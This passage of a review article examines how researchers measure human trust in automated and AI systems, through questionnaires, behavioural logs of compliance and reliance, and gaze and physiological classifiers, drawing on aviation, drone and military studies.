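In two rounds of testing with a total of 152 people, the groups of items did not separate as planned. According to Razin and Feigh, most items on understanding ended up in the same factor as those on the developers' intentions. They still rate the consistency and validity of Körber's questionnaire as good, whereas they rate the validity of Jian and colleagues' scale as "limited". Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database were more critical of Körber's questionnaire. They found that it met 8 of their 13 guidelines, partly because Körber added two items after the analysis and did not test the final factor structure on new data. Both assessments can be right, since the database's reviewers check each step of the development, while Razin and Feigh compare the questionnaire with other scales in the field, many of which have hardly any supporting evidence.

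The item "The system might make sporadic errors" is hard to interpret for learned components. Agreeing with it lowers the trust score, but the statement is true of every neural network. A well-informed pilot would agree and so score lower than a pilot who believed the landing aid was perfect. The lower score may reflect better knowledge rather than less willingness to use the aid.

### The Trust of Automated Systems Test

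Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit organisation, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) for military systems. Operators had disliked questionnaires that attributed intentions to fairly simple machines, and this had reduced the quality of the data. Of TOAST's nine items, four are about understanding, such as whether operators know what the system should do and what its limits are, and five are about performance, such as whether it works consistently. Researchers average each group separately. Tests on military-affiliated and civilian samples both supported this division into two factors. Razin and Feigh list TOAST among the questionnaires with sufficient published evidence.

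A pilot who knows exactly when a landing aid fails should get a high understanding score, even if the aid fails so often that the pilot never uses it. Razin and Feigh class understanding as something that leads to trust. Averaging all nine items would therefore make this pilot appear to trust the aid moderately.

Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, gave TOAST to 294 people recruited online, who sorted pictures of full cartridges and empty casings. A simulated aid called Helper was right either 90% or 60% of the time. Participants completed TOAST before training, after a phase in which they chose whether to use Helper for each picture, and after a phase in which they made that choice for four pictures at once. After the first phase, those with the less accurate aid trusted it less than the researchers had expected. Trust fell in both groups after the second.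 The final scores did not correlate with how much people relied on Helper. The stakes were small, as participants were paid one dollar plus bonuses of up to one dollar.

### A single rating during the task

All these questionnaires interrupt the work, so researchers usually give them between missions or at the end. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, wanted a rating to compare with what an operator was doing at that moment. Their Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) is a single rating from 1 (no trust in the recommendations) to 5 (total trust). The current value stays on the screen. One key raises it by a point, a second lowers it and a third confirms it. Participants can report their trust at any time, and a prompt flashes 30 seconds after the last report.

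They tried it with 28 adults, five of whom had worked as pilots or sensor operators for uncrewed aircraft. Participants directed four or eight simulated drones to find survivors and deliver supplies after an imaginary tornado in Houston. The system suggested flight paths, and the experimenters alternated three-minute blocks of good and poor suggestions without telling the participants. A poor suggestion might send a drone through smoke or out of the search area. Each participant flew four 12-minute missions.

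Participants opened and checked 81% of the 841 sets of recommendations before deciding. Of the sets they did not check, they rejected 96 and accepted 23. Accepting recommendations unchecked was more common when the latest trust rating was high, but the evidence is limited because this happened only 23 times. The overall link between ratings and responses was statistically significant but modest. The test also treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

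The ratings were only slightly higher when the suggestions were good, averaging 2.98 in the first three minutes of a mission, compared with 2.66 when they were poor. Only 15 of the 28 participants said afterwards that they had noticed any variation. Ratings did not differ between four and eight drones, and Hartzler and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between trust and mission success.

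The differences were much larger in a second experiment. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience in an F-16 simulator, where they commanded four simulated uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. In each mission, they had to decide which of five radar contacts were real targets and which were decoys. A tablet displayed a confidence score for each contact, supposedly based on the aircraft's combined sensors, and participants were told to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. In fact, the experimenter controlled whether the scores were accurate.

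The trust rating was on the same tablet and blinked if nobody had used it for 45 seconds. Trust averaged 3.82 in missions where the recommendations started out accurate and 2.37 where they started out inaccurate, whether or not accuracy changed later. Trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed partway through a mission, so the first few recommendations seem to have set the level.

The feedback may explain why the effect was larger than with the drones. After each decision, participants learned from a message whether the contact had really been a target, and Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to ratings made soon after the message. So the experiment shows that trust ratings change when somebody points out errors, but a mine analyst at sea rarely gets such feedback.

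The rating had a correlation of 0.59 with a version of Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, a questionnaire that participants completed after each mission, so each measure accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the other. The questionnaire significantly predicted how often participants followed recommendations (a correlation of 0.48) and how accurately they identified targets (0.41), but the rating predicted neither significantly. Inaccurate recommendations would lower both trust and the number of correct identifications, so the questionnaire's correlation with accuracy may not mean that trust improved performance.

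### How researchers use the scales

Better-tested questionnaires have existed for years, but many researchers don't use them. A 2019 systematic review covered 44 articles on trust in automation. In 33 (75%), the researchers used only subjective measures, and in 18 (41%), they used a measure they had created themselves.

Razin and Feigh looked at 173 experiments published up to June 2021 and found 62 different questionnaires with more than two items. About a third of the experiments used home-made questions. Roughly one in eight relied on a single question and another one in eight on two. About half of the 62 questionnaires had either no evidence of consistency or validity, or only Cronbach's alpha. Results from such measures are hard to combine. If one team finds that pilots trust a landing aid and another finds that they do not, the difference may be due to the questions they asked.

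Established scales do not fully solve the problem, because researchers often change them. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI alter the original questionnaire, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence" or dropping items. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers only the scale of Jian and colleagues, warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated measure.

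Some changes are reasonable. An experimenter may well hesitate to ask a pilot whether a runway detector is "underhanded". The scale's alpha tends to stay above 0.85 even when researchers remove many items, but this shows only that the remaining answers agree with each other. A version without the distrust items measures something narrower, and its average is not comparable with one from the full scale. Scharowski and colleagues themselves changed "system" to "AI", but unlike most researchers who change the scale, they checked the factors and consistency of the new version before using the scores.

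Shortening a scale is another change that needs testing. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the full scale of Jian and colleagues on several AI applications, then validated a short form separately.

### Does the wording produce the result?

Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states, which looks like trust if every item is favourable. Some scales mix favourable and unfavourable items to cancel out this tendency, but the mixture causes other problems. The table below shows invented answers on the scale of Jian and colleagues. Its last column gives the traditional single score, calculated with the five distrust items reversed.

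| Operator | Trust items | Distrust items | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with no strong view | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.83 |
| Experienced analyst who trusts the software on sand but not on rock | 5.0 | 5.8 | 3.83 |
| Person who agrees with almost everything | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.33 |

A single score for trust and distrust places a person who habitually agrees with questionnaire items near the middle of the scale, which is roughly right. With two separate scores, the same person appears to have strong trust and strong distrust at once, and the researcher cannot distinguish this response habit from the genuinely mixed feelings of an experienced analyst.

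Unfavourable items tend to form a separate factor in any questionnaire, partly because some people misread or skip them. The two factors in Jian and colleagues' scale could therefore result from the wording. Scharowski and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. They add that the two scores relate differently to emotion. Trust correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings and −0.32 with negative ones, while distrust correlated at −0.17 and 0.46.

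This reply is only partly convincing. Favourable items went with pleasant emotion words and unfavourable items with unpleasant ones, but a wording effect would produce the same pattern. The reply would be more persuasive if the two scores predicted different actions, for example if distrust predicted when analysts recheck an image and trust did not. Without such evidence, reporting both scores is still sensible because it loses no information, but it does not show that operators have two separate attitudes. Razin and Feigh suggest another way to discourage automatic agreement: keep the statements favourable and reverse the order of the answer options for some of them.

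The questions may also change the operator's attitude. An operator who had never thought of a navigation system as deceptive may start to wonder after reading an item about deception. Razin and Feigh consider this a possible bias in every questionnaire that openly mentions trust.

### Can one number cover several functions?

A pilot may trust a landing aid to find the runway but doubt its position estimate. An overall rating then depends on which function the pilot has in mind, and it may change from one landing to the next even if the pilot's trust in each function stays the same. The table shows a related problem, in which the newcomer and the experienced analyst have the same score for different reasons.

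The obvious remedy is to ask about each function separately. Muir's scale already included questions about parts of a system, and so did SATI, a questionnaire that Goillau and colleagues developed for air-traffic control in 2003. CONS is also fairly specific, because participants in the drone experiment rated only the flight-path recommendations.

Questionnaires can also ask about trust in a particular situation. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* (2020) includes a study in which people drove one route with automated lane keeping and another with both lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. The results supported situational trust as distinct from general trust. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, however, situational trust correlated at 0.85 with the ordinary trust score. This is unsurprising when people have seen a system in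 only one situation. The distinction probably matters more for operators who know a component in both good and bad weather.

Even with more detailed ratings, it is unclear how a given number relates to the operator's next decision. In the work on SATI, controllers tended to see trust as yes or no. They would use a system only if their confidence reached a certain level, and most could say what that level was. A fall from 4 to 3 might therefore make one controller switch the system off and make no difference to another. Hartzler and colleagues have considered replacing the five-point scale with a choice between trust and no trust. This would be quicker in the field, but it would miss any change in trust that doesn't cross the controller's threshold.

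### Are answers after the event too late?

When operators fill in a questionnaire at the end of a mission, they sum up many minutes in a few ratings. These ratings can miss changes along the way, such as trust falling after an early error and then recovering. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* argues that infrequent ratings are a poor way to measure an attitude that changes during use. Operators may also know by the end how the mission turned out, and a good outcome can make the system look better than it did during the mission.

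CONS avoids the delay but has other problems. In the drone experiment, participants often ignored the prompt until a researcher reminded them aloud, and the reminders may have added to their workload. The analysis assumed that a rating stayed valid until the next one, so an operator who was too busy to press a key counted as one whose trust had not changed. This matters most in an emergency, when trust may change quickly and nobody has time to report it. Leaving the current value on the screen may also encourage people to confirm it without much thought. A single item is less stable than an average of several, so some of the change between ratings is noise.

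In the F-16 experiment, the questionnaire after the mission predicted both compliance and accuracy, while the rating during it predicted neither, which suggests that immediate ratings are not always better. The two methods may suit different purposes. Razin and Feigh recommend longer questionnaires before and after a task, to find out why people trust a system, and short ones during it. They advise at least three items where possible, even in the short ones. One key press is probably the most that a researcher can reasonably ask of a pilot on final approach.

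## Behavioural measures and how they relate to ratings

A pilot on final approach has no time for a questionnaire, but the aircraft can record every alert, key press and change of mode. Researchers use these logs to measure dependence without interrupting the operator. The logs show what the operator did and when, but not why, and each measure in the table can change while trust stays the same.

| Measure | How to compute it from the log | A cause other than trust |
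|---|---|---|
| Agreement with alerts (compliance) | Alerts the operator acts on, divided by all alerts | How obvious the target is without the aid |
| Inaction without alerts (reliance) | Silences in which the operator takes no action, divided by all silences | How rare the operator believes targets are |
| Switching to the system's answer | Changes to the system's answer, divided by cases where the operator's first answer differed | Doubt about the first answer |
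| Time in automatic mode | Minutes engaged, divided by minutes available | Which mode is the default |
| Takeovers | Switches to manual control per hour of automatic operation | A wish to keep manual skills in practice |
| Response time | Time of the response minus time of the alert | Workload |
| Requests for raw data | Outputs for which the operator opens the underlying data, divided by all outputs | How much effort a request takes |

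### What the counts leave out

Suppose mine-detection software marks 50 of 200 sonar images and the analyst reports a mine in 40 of them. Compliance is 80%. Of the 150 unmarked images, the analyst reports no mine in 141, so reliance is 94%. The analyst might have given most of these answers without the software, even though the high rates suggest heavy dependence on it. If the same analyst, working alone on comparable images, would report a mine in 70% of the first group and no mine in 92% of the second, the software has raised the two rates by only 10 and 2 percentage points. Agreement is therefore hard to interpret without a session in which the software is off.

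Switching deals with this problem differently, by having the analyst answer before and after seeing the software's answer. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the analyst changes to the software's answer, so 8 changes in 20 disagreements is a rate of 40%. The drawback is that the analyst has to search every image before seeing the software's marks, which is not how people use such software at sea.

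Even the definition of agreement can mislead. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) defines compliance as the share of alerts after which the operator reports a target, whether or not the alert is right. The study tested 112 professional airport screeners with X-ray images of cabin bags and a simulated explosives detector. Sometimes the detector marked a harmless part of a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere in it. By this definition, a screener who ignored the mark, found the weapon and rejected the bag would count as complying with the alert. Screeners also missed more knives when the detector marked the wrong place, perhaps because a mark can draw an operator's eyes whatever the operator thinks of the software.

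Time in automatic mode depends strongly on the task being automated. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a US Army study in which 17 aviators performed four simulated tasks at once, with simulated automation available for each. Each aviator flew four trials of about five minutes, 68 in all. Without prompting, they handed over resource management in 59 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. The first two tasks need continuous attention, which is probably why the aviators handed them over more often.

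In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) studied an imperfect collision-avoidance aid in a simulated farm vehicle and counted certain key presses as signs that people were not relying on it. People who had driven farm vehicles depended less on the alarms than people who had not. The experienced drivers may have trusted the aid less, or they may have needed it less.

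### Misses and false alarms

Meyer proposed in 2001 that false alarms should lower compliance because they make alerts less believable, and that misses should lower reliance because they make the absence of an alert less believable.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested that independence with 32 students, who used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Three of the four groups had a simulated aid that spoke an alert when it classified the gauge as outside its safe range, and the fourth had no aid. Each student completed 80 trials and knew which kind of error to expect.

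| Aid | Alerts that were right | Silences that were right | Agreement with correct alerts | Agreement with correct silences | Response time to a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 96% | 93% | 0.41 s |
| False alarms only | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 93% | 92% | 1.69 s |
| Misses only | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 100% | 82% | 0.37 s |

On these figures alone, the effects of misses and false alarms are almost completely separate. Misses made students agree less often with the aid's silences but did not reduce their compliance with its alerts. False alarms made students four times slower to respond to a true alert, but these students agreed with silences about as often as those with the perfect aid.

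The tracking task gave a different result. Students who relied fully on the aid could ignore the gauge until they heard an alert, and so track the target well. Before any alert, the false-alarm group tracked much worse than the group with the perfect aid, and no better than the group whose aid missed failures. They were apparently checking the gauge while their aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms lower both compliance and reliance, whereas misses lower only reliance.

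They offer three possible explanations. The many alerts may have disrupted the tracking. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may have given the students a general impression that the aid was bad. Or the students may have looked at the gauge early so that they could judge the next alert faster. They could have done this without distrusting the aid's silences. An alert came in 72 of the 80 trials, and 32 of those alerts were false, so it was reasonable to prepare for an alert.

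Measurements of where people look support part of the theory. In Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. Pilots spent 5.7% of their viewing time on the system gauges with a perfect aid, 13.0% with no aid and 18.6% with an aid prone to misses. With an aid prone to false alarms, they spent 11.3%, so false alarms also led pilots to look at the gauges somewhat more when the aid was silent.

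Busy pilots responded to alerts much more slowly when their aid was prone to false alarms. Those with the perfect aid first looked at the gauges an average of 4.5 seconds after an alert and responded after 4.8 seconds. With the aid prone to false alarms, the first look took 16 seconds and the response 23.3. About 11.5 of the extra 18.5 seconds passed before the pilots looked at the gauges, and they spent the other 7 checking whether the alert was true. A single response time combines the two delays, but pilots who are slow to look may need quite different training from pilots who check carefully.

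If false alarms have a broader effect than misses because they are easier to notice, making misses equally noticeable should remove the difference. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two errors equally noticeable for 68 people who monitored simulated drones with an imperfect collision-avoidance aid. Trust ratings fell by similar amounts for both kinds of error. Compliance was higher with the aid prone to misses, and reliance was higher with the aid prone to false alarms, as the theory predicts. But Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, cite evidence that aids prone to false alarms can cause more disuse even when both errors look alike, so noticeability probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

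There is good evidence that false alarms make people slower and less willing to act on alerts, and that misses make them check when there is no alert. The evidence does not support treating compliance and reliance as fully independent, because false alarms often affect both. In the experiment by Jackson and colleagues, two groups with similar trust ratings behaved in opposite ways, so ratings cannot replace counts of compliance and reliance.

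### Do people who trust more depend more?

The most direct evidence comes from a review in Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. Patton and Wickens (2024) followed it with a journal article, *The relationship of trust and dependence*. The review included only studies that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence from what people did. Patton found 25 correlations between trust and compliance, reliance or use of the automation, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71, with a weighted mean of 0.15. Trust thus accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. Knowing only that one pilot rated a landing aid higher than another did would barely help a researcher guess which of them used it more.

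This mean is less reliable than it looks, because the 25 correlations come from only ten papers, and several papers contributed more than one correlation from the same people. One paper supplied five, two based on 360 people and three on groups of 120, who appear to be the same 360. If each correlation is weighted by its listed sample size, that paper has half of the total weight. The weighted mean is about 0.16 with that paper and 0.10 without it. The dissertation also gives the mean as 0.13 and 0.11 in later passages. The second decimal place therefore means little, but all of these values are small, so the conclusion still holds.

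The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from six people in one of Muir and Moray's experiments on a simulated plant. With so few people, it is compatible with a true value from about −0.24 to 0.97. Another group of six in the same paper had a correlation of −0.16. Selective reporting may push the mean in the opposite direction from these corrections. Patton notes that one paper reported its significant correlation for reliance but gave no value for compliance, which was not significant.

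The average also combines different kinds of behaviour. All nine correlations with reliance are positive, between 0.11 and 0.47. The ten with compliance run from −0.22 to 0.45, and the six with switching the automation on or leaving it on run from −0.23 to 0.71. These differences could be due to chance, given the repeated samples, or ratings could be slightly more closely related to whether people leave a silent system alone than to whether they obey an alert.

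Patton treated monitoring separately and found a mean correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people looked at the automation, so people who trusted it more looked at it less. Patton therefore suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of three correlations from two samples of 35 and six people. The larger of the two correlations from the 35-person sample, −0.27, is compatible with no relationship.

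Requests for raw data had the opposite relationship with trust. In a study of 45 people who could open additional information before accepting or rejecting the automation's advice, those with more trust opened it more often (a correlation of 0.35). Patton left this study out of the mean correlation of −0.31 because a click takes more effort than a glance. That is a fair reason, but including the study would have weakened the mean to −0.14. At the least, researchers should not assume that a request for more data indicates distrust.

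Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose about twice as fast. The exact ratio depends on how one compares points on a rating scale with percentages of accepted advice. Still, if a navy improved its mine detector, analysts' trust ratings would probably rise more than their logged acceptance of its advice.

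### Differences between people and changes within one person

Trust and dependence can both rise and fall with a system's reliability, even though people who trust the system more do not depend on it much more than others do. The correlations in the review compare different people, so they do not show what happens when one person's trust changes. The invented figures below show three analysts who use the same software on two kinds of seabed.

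| Analyst | Trust on rock | Marks accepted on rock | Trust on sand | Marks accepted on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60% | 4 | 80% |
| B | 3 | 40% | 5 | 60% |
| C | 4 | 60% | 6 | 80% |

On each seabed, the correlation between trust and acceptance across the three analysts is zero. Yet every analyst accepts 20 percentage points more marks when their trust rises by two points. Analyst B may be more confident than the others in reading sonar images, and analyst C may give higher ratings to everything. Such lasting differences hide the relationship when researchers compare analysts with each other, but cancel out when they compare each analyst with themselves.

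When everyone in an experiment uses the same aid under the same conditions, lasting differences of this kind make up most of the variation in trust, so one should expect a weak correlation. The weak correlation is a serious problem for anyone who wants to identify overtrusting pilots from a questionnaire, but it matters less for finding out whether a particular pilot's trust has dropped since last week.

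The experiments on reliability fit the idea of a stronger relationship between trust and dependence within a person, but they don't prove it. Patton found that few of these experiments reported the two together in enough detail to calculate how one changed with the other. A better aid could also raise both without either affecting the other. Researchers need repeated measurements of both from the same people.

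Ranes and colleagues had such data, because their aviators completed Jian and colleagues' trust scale after every trial. The scores did not significantly predict how long the automation was engaged, how often the aviators handed over a task unprompted, or whether they followed a prompt to do so. However, the aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, so there was little change in use that trust could explain. With only seventeen people completing four short trials each, the study was also too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

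### Self-confidence

Lee and Moray suggested in 1992 that operators weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in doing the job manually, and use the automation when trust is greater. A pilot who trusts a landing aid may still land manually because they trust their own flying more. The correlations that Patton's review reports from Lee and Moray's study are consistent with this. Among 18 people, higher trust, considered alone, was associated with slightly less use of the automation.

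In the first of Patton's three experiments, about 150 students dispatched trucks in a simulated warehouse while matching package codes, and twice chose whether to switch on an alerting aid that was right about 86% of the time. Those who never used the aid trusted it least. Students who used it once and those who used it twice did not differ in trust, but self-confidence was lower the more students had used the aid. Patton asked about trust only after the choice, to avoid influencing that choice, so some of the ratings may reflect the experience of using the aid.

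The other two experiments involved a learned component. Participants moved their own ship around a screen and tried to identify which other ship was hunting or shadowing them from how the ships moved. Two machine-learning models, each trained on one kind of hostile movement, highlighted suspicious ships. In the third experiment, with 86 people in the analysis, participants could switch this aid on or off for each trial. They used it in 45% of trials with 2 other ships and in 78% of trials with 15. Average trust barely changed, from 3.20 to 3.21, while self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. Using the usage logs to measure trust would therefore have wrongly shown a large increase.

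Across all conditions, use of the aid correlated at only 0.12 with trust, at −0.28 with self-confidence and at 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. The difference predicted use best, but only slightly better than self-confidence did, and it explained only about 10% of the variation. Subtracting one rating from another also combines the noise in both. Patton tried to avoid this by asking people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task, but the answers predicted use less well (0.24).

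However, Patton cites an experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer in which trust, rather than self-confidence, affected reliance. The aid in that experiment was always on. Self-confidence may matter more than trust when people decide whether to switch an aid on, but less when they decide whether to believe one that is already running. Too few studies have measured both to settle this.

Self-confidence is also a poor guide to ability. In Patton's second experiment, how well people did without the aid was unrelated to how often they chose to use it. Some did badly alone but left off an aid that would have helped. Scores that compare behaviour with the system's reliability directly assess whether such a choice was a mistake, which is a separate question from why people made it.

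### Workload and the lack of an alternative

A harder task can make people depend more on an aid even when it also makes the aid less accurate. In the second experiment, the learned aid highlighted the hostile ship by the end of 89% of trials with 5 ships but only 62% of trials with 20. People still used it more with 20 ships (63% of trials) than with 5 (52%). Their own accuracy had also dropped, from 46% to 24%, so the aid could still be worth using. If use were taken as a measure of trust, people would appear to have trusted the aid most when it was least accurate.

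The Army aviators showed a similar effect of workload. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt to engage the automation and 15.9 when they did not. The prompts appeared only after performance on a task had dropped below a threshold, so an aviator may have followed one because they were struggling rather than because they trusted the automation.

Workload affects different measures in different ways. Patton describes one experiment in which a heavier workload went with more trust and more compliance but less reliance. In a second, people under load looked less at the automated task although their trust had not changed. In a third, they looked less although their trust had fallen. If looking less were a sign of trust, one would expect them to have looked more, but busy people have less time to look at anything.

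An overworked operator may have no choice but to rely on the software, and the log then looks the same as that of a colleague who trusts it completely. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust links a system's errors to an operator's behaviour only if the operator has a clear choice and depending on the system involves some risk. Laboratory tasks often involve no such risk, and operational tasks may not give the operator a clear choice.

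Patton suggests that operators who have to depend on a system they do not trust feel more stress and keep checking it, which takes attention away from their other tasks. The log would record them as fully dependent, and only their gaze or their performance on those other tasks would suggest their distrust.

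## Continuous estimates from gaze, body signals and mathematical models

Gaze can show doubts that don't appear in a log of key presses, and a camera can record it without interrupting the operator. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate trust from moment to moment. Some use gaze or body signals such as heart rate, and others predict trust from the successes and failures an operator has seen.

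Researchers want a running estimate of trust mainly so that the system can respond to it. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) proposes this for a fighter aircraft that flies itself in a dogfight while the pilot does other work and can take over at any time. Software would estimate the pilot's trust from heart rate, skin conductance, gaze and takeovers, and the autonomy's likely performance from its record in similar situations. If the pilot's trust did not match the expected performance, the helmet display would show cues to correct it, such as the estimated chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. *A Multi-Domain Robotic Teammate Framework* (Scielzo and Kocak, 2021) proposes much the same for air and undersea operations.

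A wrong estimate of trust could do harm in such a scheme. For example, if the software misclassified a busy pilot as distrustful, it might add information to the display just when the pilot had the least time to read it.

### From a signal to an estimate

Most of these estimates come from a classifier, a program that learns to sort recordings into categories such as low and high trust. To build one, researchers record signals while people use a system, along with a label that indicates their trust at the time, usually a rating. They cut the recording into short windows and reduce each window to a few numbers, called features, such as the average heart rate or the time spent looking at each part of the screen. A learning algorithm finds a rule that links the features to the labels. Finally, the researchers test the rule on recordings they kept out of the training, counting how often the result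 matches the label.

Which recordings researchers keep out of training matters a great deal. People differ in their resting heart rate, how much they sweat and how they look around a screen, so a classifier that works on new recordings of the same people may fail on others. Only a test on new people shows whether a navy could use the classifier with an analyst who had never been recorded.

Accuracy can also be misleading when one label is more common than the others, as it is when mines are rare. If three quarters of the labels are "low trust", a program that always answers "low trust" will be 75% accurate.

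### Gaze

The best-supported finding is that people who trust automation more check it less. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023), a study with NASA, combined three experiments in which automation helped people monitor a system. It distinguished trust based on the automation's performance, on how it works and on what it is for. People with more performance-based trust looked less often at the monitoring task, which agrees in direction with the average correlation in Patton's review. The other two kinds of trust had no such relationship with gaze, so gaze may mainly reflect how well people think the automation works, which is also what many trust questionnaires measure.

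Time spent looking at a display can rise or fall with trust, depending on what the display shows. In the NASA experiments, people looked at the monitoring task to check the automation, and higher trust went with less looking. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* found the reverse among 34 people using a simulated car that drove itself but sometimes handed control back. Those with higher trust looked at the displays inside the car more often and for longer. A driver who looks at a tablet is not looking at the road, and may be relying on the car to watch it.

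Gaze also changes for reasons that have little to do with trust. Alerts and moving objects attract it, and workload affects it along with other behavioural measures.

### Skin conductance, heart rate and brain signals

Skin conducts electricity better when a person sweats. Conductance rises with stress, effort, surprise and heat, so a rise during a dogfight could be due to the pilot's doubts about the autopilot or to the opponent. Hu and colleagues (2016) combined skin conductance with brain signals from nine electrodes in driving scenarios. In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) report that this method classified trust correctly in 71% of responses, but they found it unclear whether the result would carry over to other situations. Because the 71% is for both signals together, it does not show how much skin conductance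 contributed.

Even recording the signal can be difficult. In the F-16 simulator experiment with simulated target recommendations, Scielzo and Lin gave participants a wristband that measured skin conductance and pulse. Because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless connection and the researchers made mistakes, the only usable wristband data were the pilots' pulse readings.

Heart rate rises with physical effort, stress and excitement, and in a real fighter also with the forces of a tight turn. In Scielzo and Lin's study, messages told pilots whether a contact had been a real target. Scielzo and Lin compared heart rate in the 30 seconds before and after each message with heart rate during the rest of the mission. On a logarithmic scale, relative to each pilot's usual level, it averaged −0.03 near the messages and −0.01 elsewhere. The difference was statistically significant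 but only about 7% of a standard deviation.

Scielzo and Lin describe a preliminary relationship between heart rate and trust. However, they combined messages that should have raised trust with messages that should have lowered it, so they did not compare high trust with low trust. Heart rate could have changed because the pilots were attacking a target or waiting for the result.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp. It responds to attention, drowsiness and noticing an error, but also picks up blinks and tense muscles. Noticing an error is a likely first step towards lower trust, but an operator may excuse the error. Gibbs and colleagues cite a study by Choo and Nam (2022) in which a neural network classified trust from EEG with 94% accuracy while people monitored a system. This does not show that EEG alone is better than the combination that reached 71%, because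 the tasks differed and the mix of labels may have too.

### Gaze in the drone experiment

Gibbs and colleagues, from Southern Methodist University and the training company CAE, tried to classify trust from gaze alone. They used recordings from Hartzler and colleagues' drone experiment, in which a simulated aid suggested both good and poor flight paths, and labeled them with the participants' running trust ratings (CONS).

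The researchers recruited 31 people but excluded three who had not followed the instructions and six whose ratings hardly varied. A classifier cannot learn to separate high from low trust in a person who reports only one level, but a system in use would also have to handle operators whose trust stays the same.

For the remaining 22 participants, the researchers divided each person's ratings into low and high trust at that person's median. They made a heat map of where the person looked on the screen in the 30 seconds before each rating, then reduced it to 20 numbers. The heat maps were more scattered when trust was low, which the researchers attribute to people checking the system's suggestions. However, poor flight paths may have given participants more of the on-screen map to inspect, regardless of their trust. The test data also contained about three times as many low-trust cases as high-trust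 ones, and a larger set of heat maps tends to contain more variety.

They then trained three kinds of classifier, each on 80% of one person's data, and tested them on the rest. The last row of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Accuracy | Low-trust cases found | "Low trust" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76% | 100% | 76% |
| Random forest | 74% | 97% | 76% |
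| Nearest neighbours | 70% | 89% | 76% |
| Answering "low trust" every time | about 76% | 100% | about 76% |

The table does not support Gibbs and colleagues' conclusion that classifying trust from gaze is viable. The best classifier found all the low-trust cases because it predicted low trust almost every time, and it did no better than a program that ignored gaze. The other two sometimes predicted high trust, which made them less accurate. The labels were probably so skewed towards low trust because many ratings on a five-point scale equal the median, and the researchers seem to have counted those as low.

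A classifier trained on some participants and tested on others performed poorly, so the method would need training data from every new operator. A pupil-based measure of mental effort was not significantly related to trust, and adding it barely changed the results. Scielzo and Lin nevertheless cited the study a year later as a preliminary model that could classify trust accurately.

### Pilots in real aircraft

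Few studies have measured trust in flight, where the risk is real. DARPA's *ACE* describes the Air Combat Evolution programme, the US military research agency's effort to measure, calibrate, increase and predict pilots' trust in autonomous dogfighting. The company SoarTech led the first phase of the trust research. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, the team modelled trust from what pilots did with the system and from physiological data.

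Air Force test pilots then flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses. The university's Operator Performance Laboratory described these data only as "clues as to whether the pilot is trusting the AI or not". *Automating Flight Control*, a trade-press article, reports that the AI controlled the L-29 only through a safety pilot, who carried out its commands. The test pilots still faced real danger and real forces on their bodies.

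*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports on nine pilots and nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers identified three possible indicators of trust that a computer could calculate during the flight: whether pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it, and their mental workload. They used conventional trust ratings to validate the indicators. They had not yet determined which values indicated overtrust or undertrust, so they could not use the indicators to choose whether a display should encourage the pilot or urge caution.

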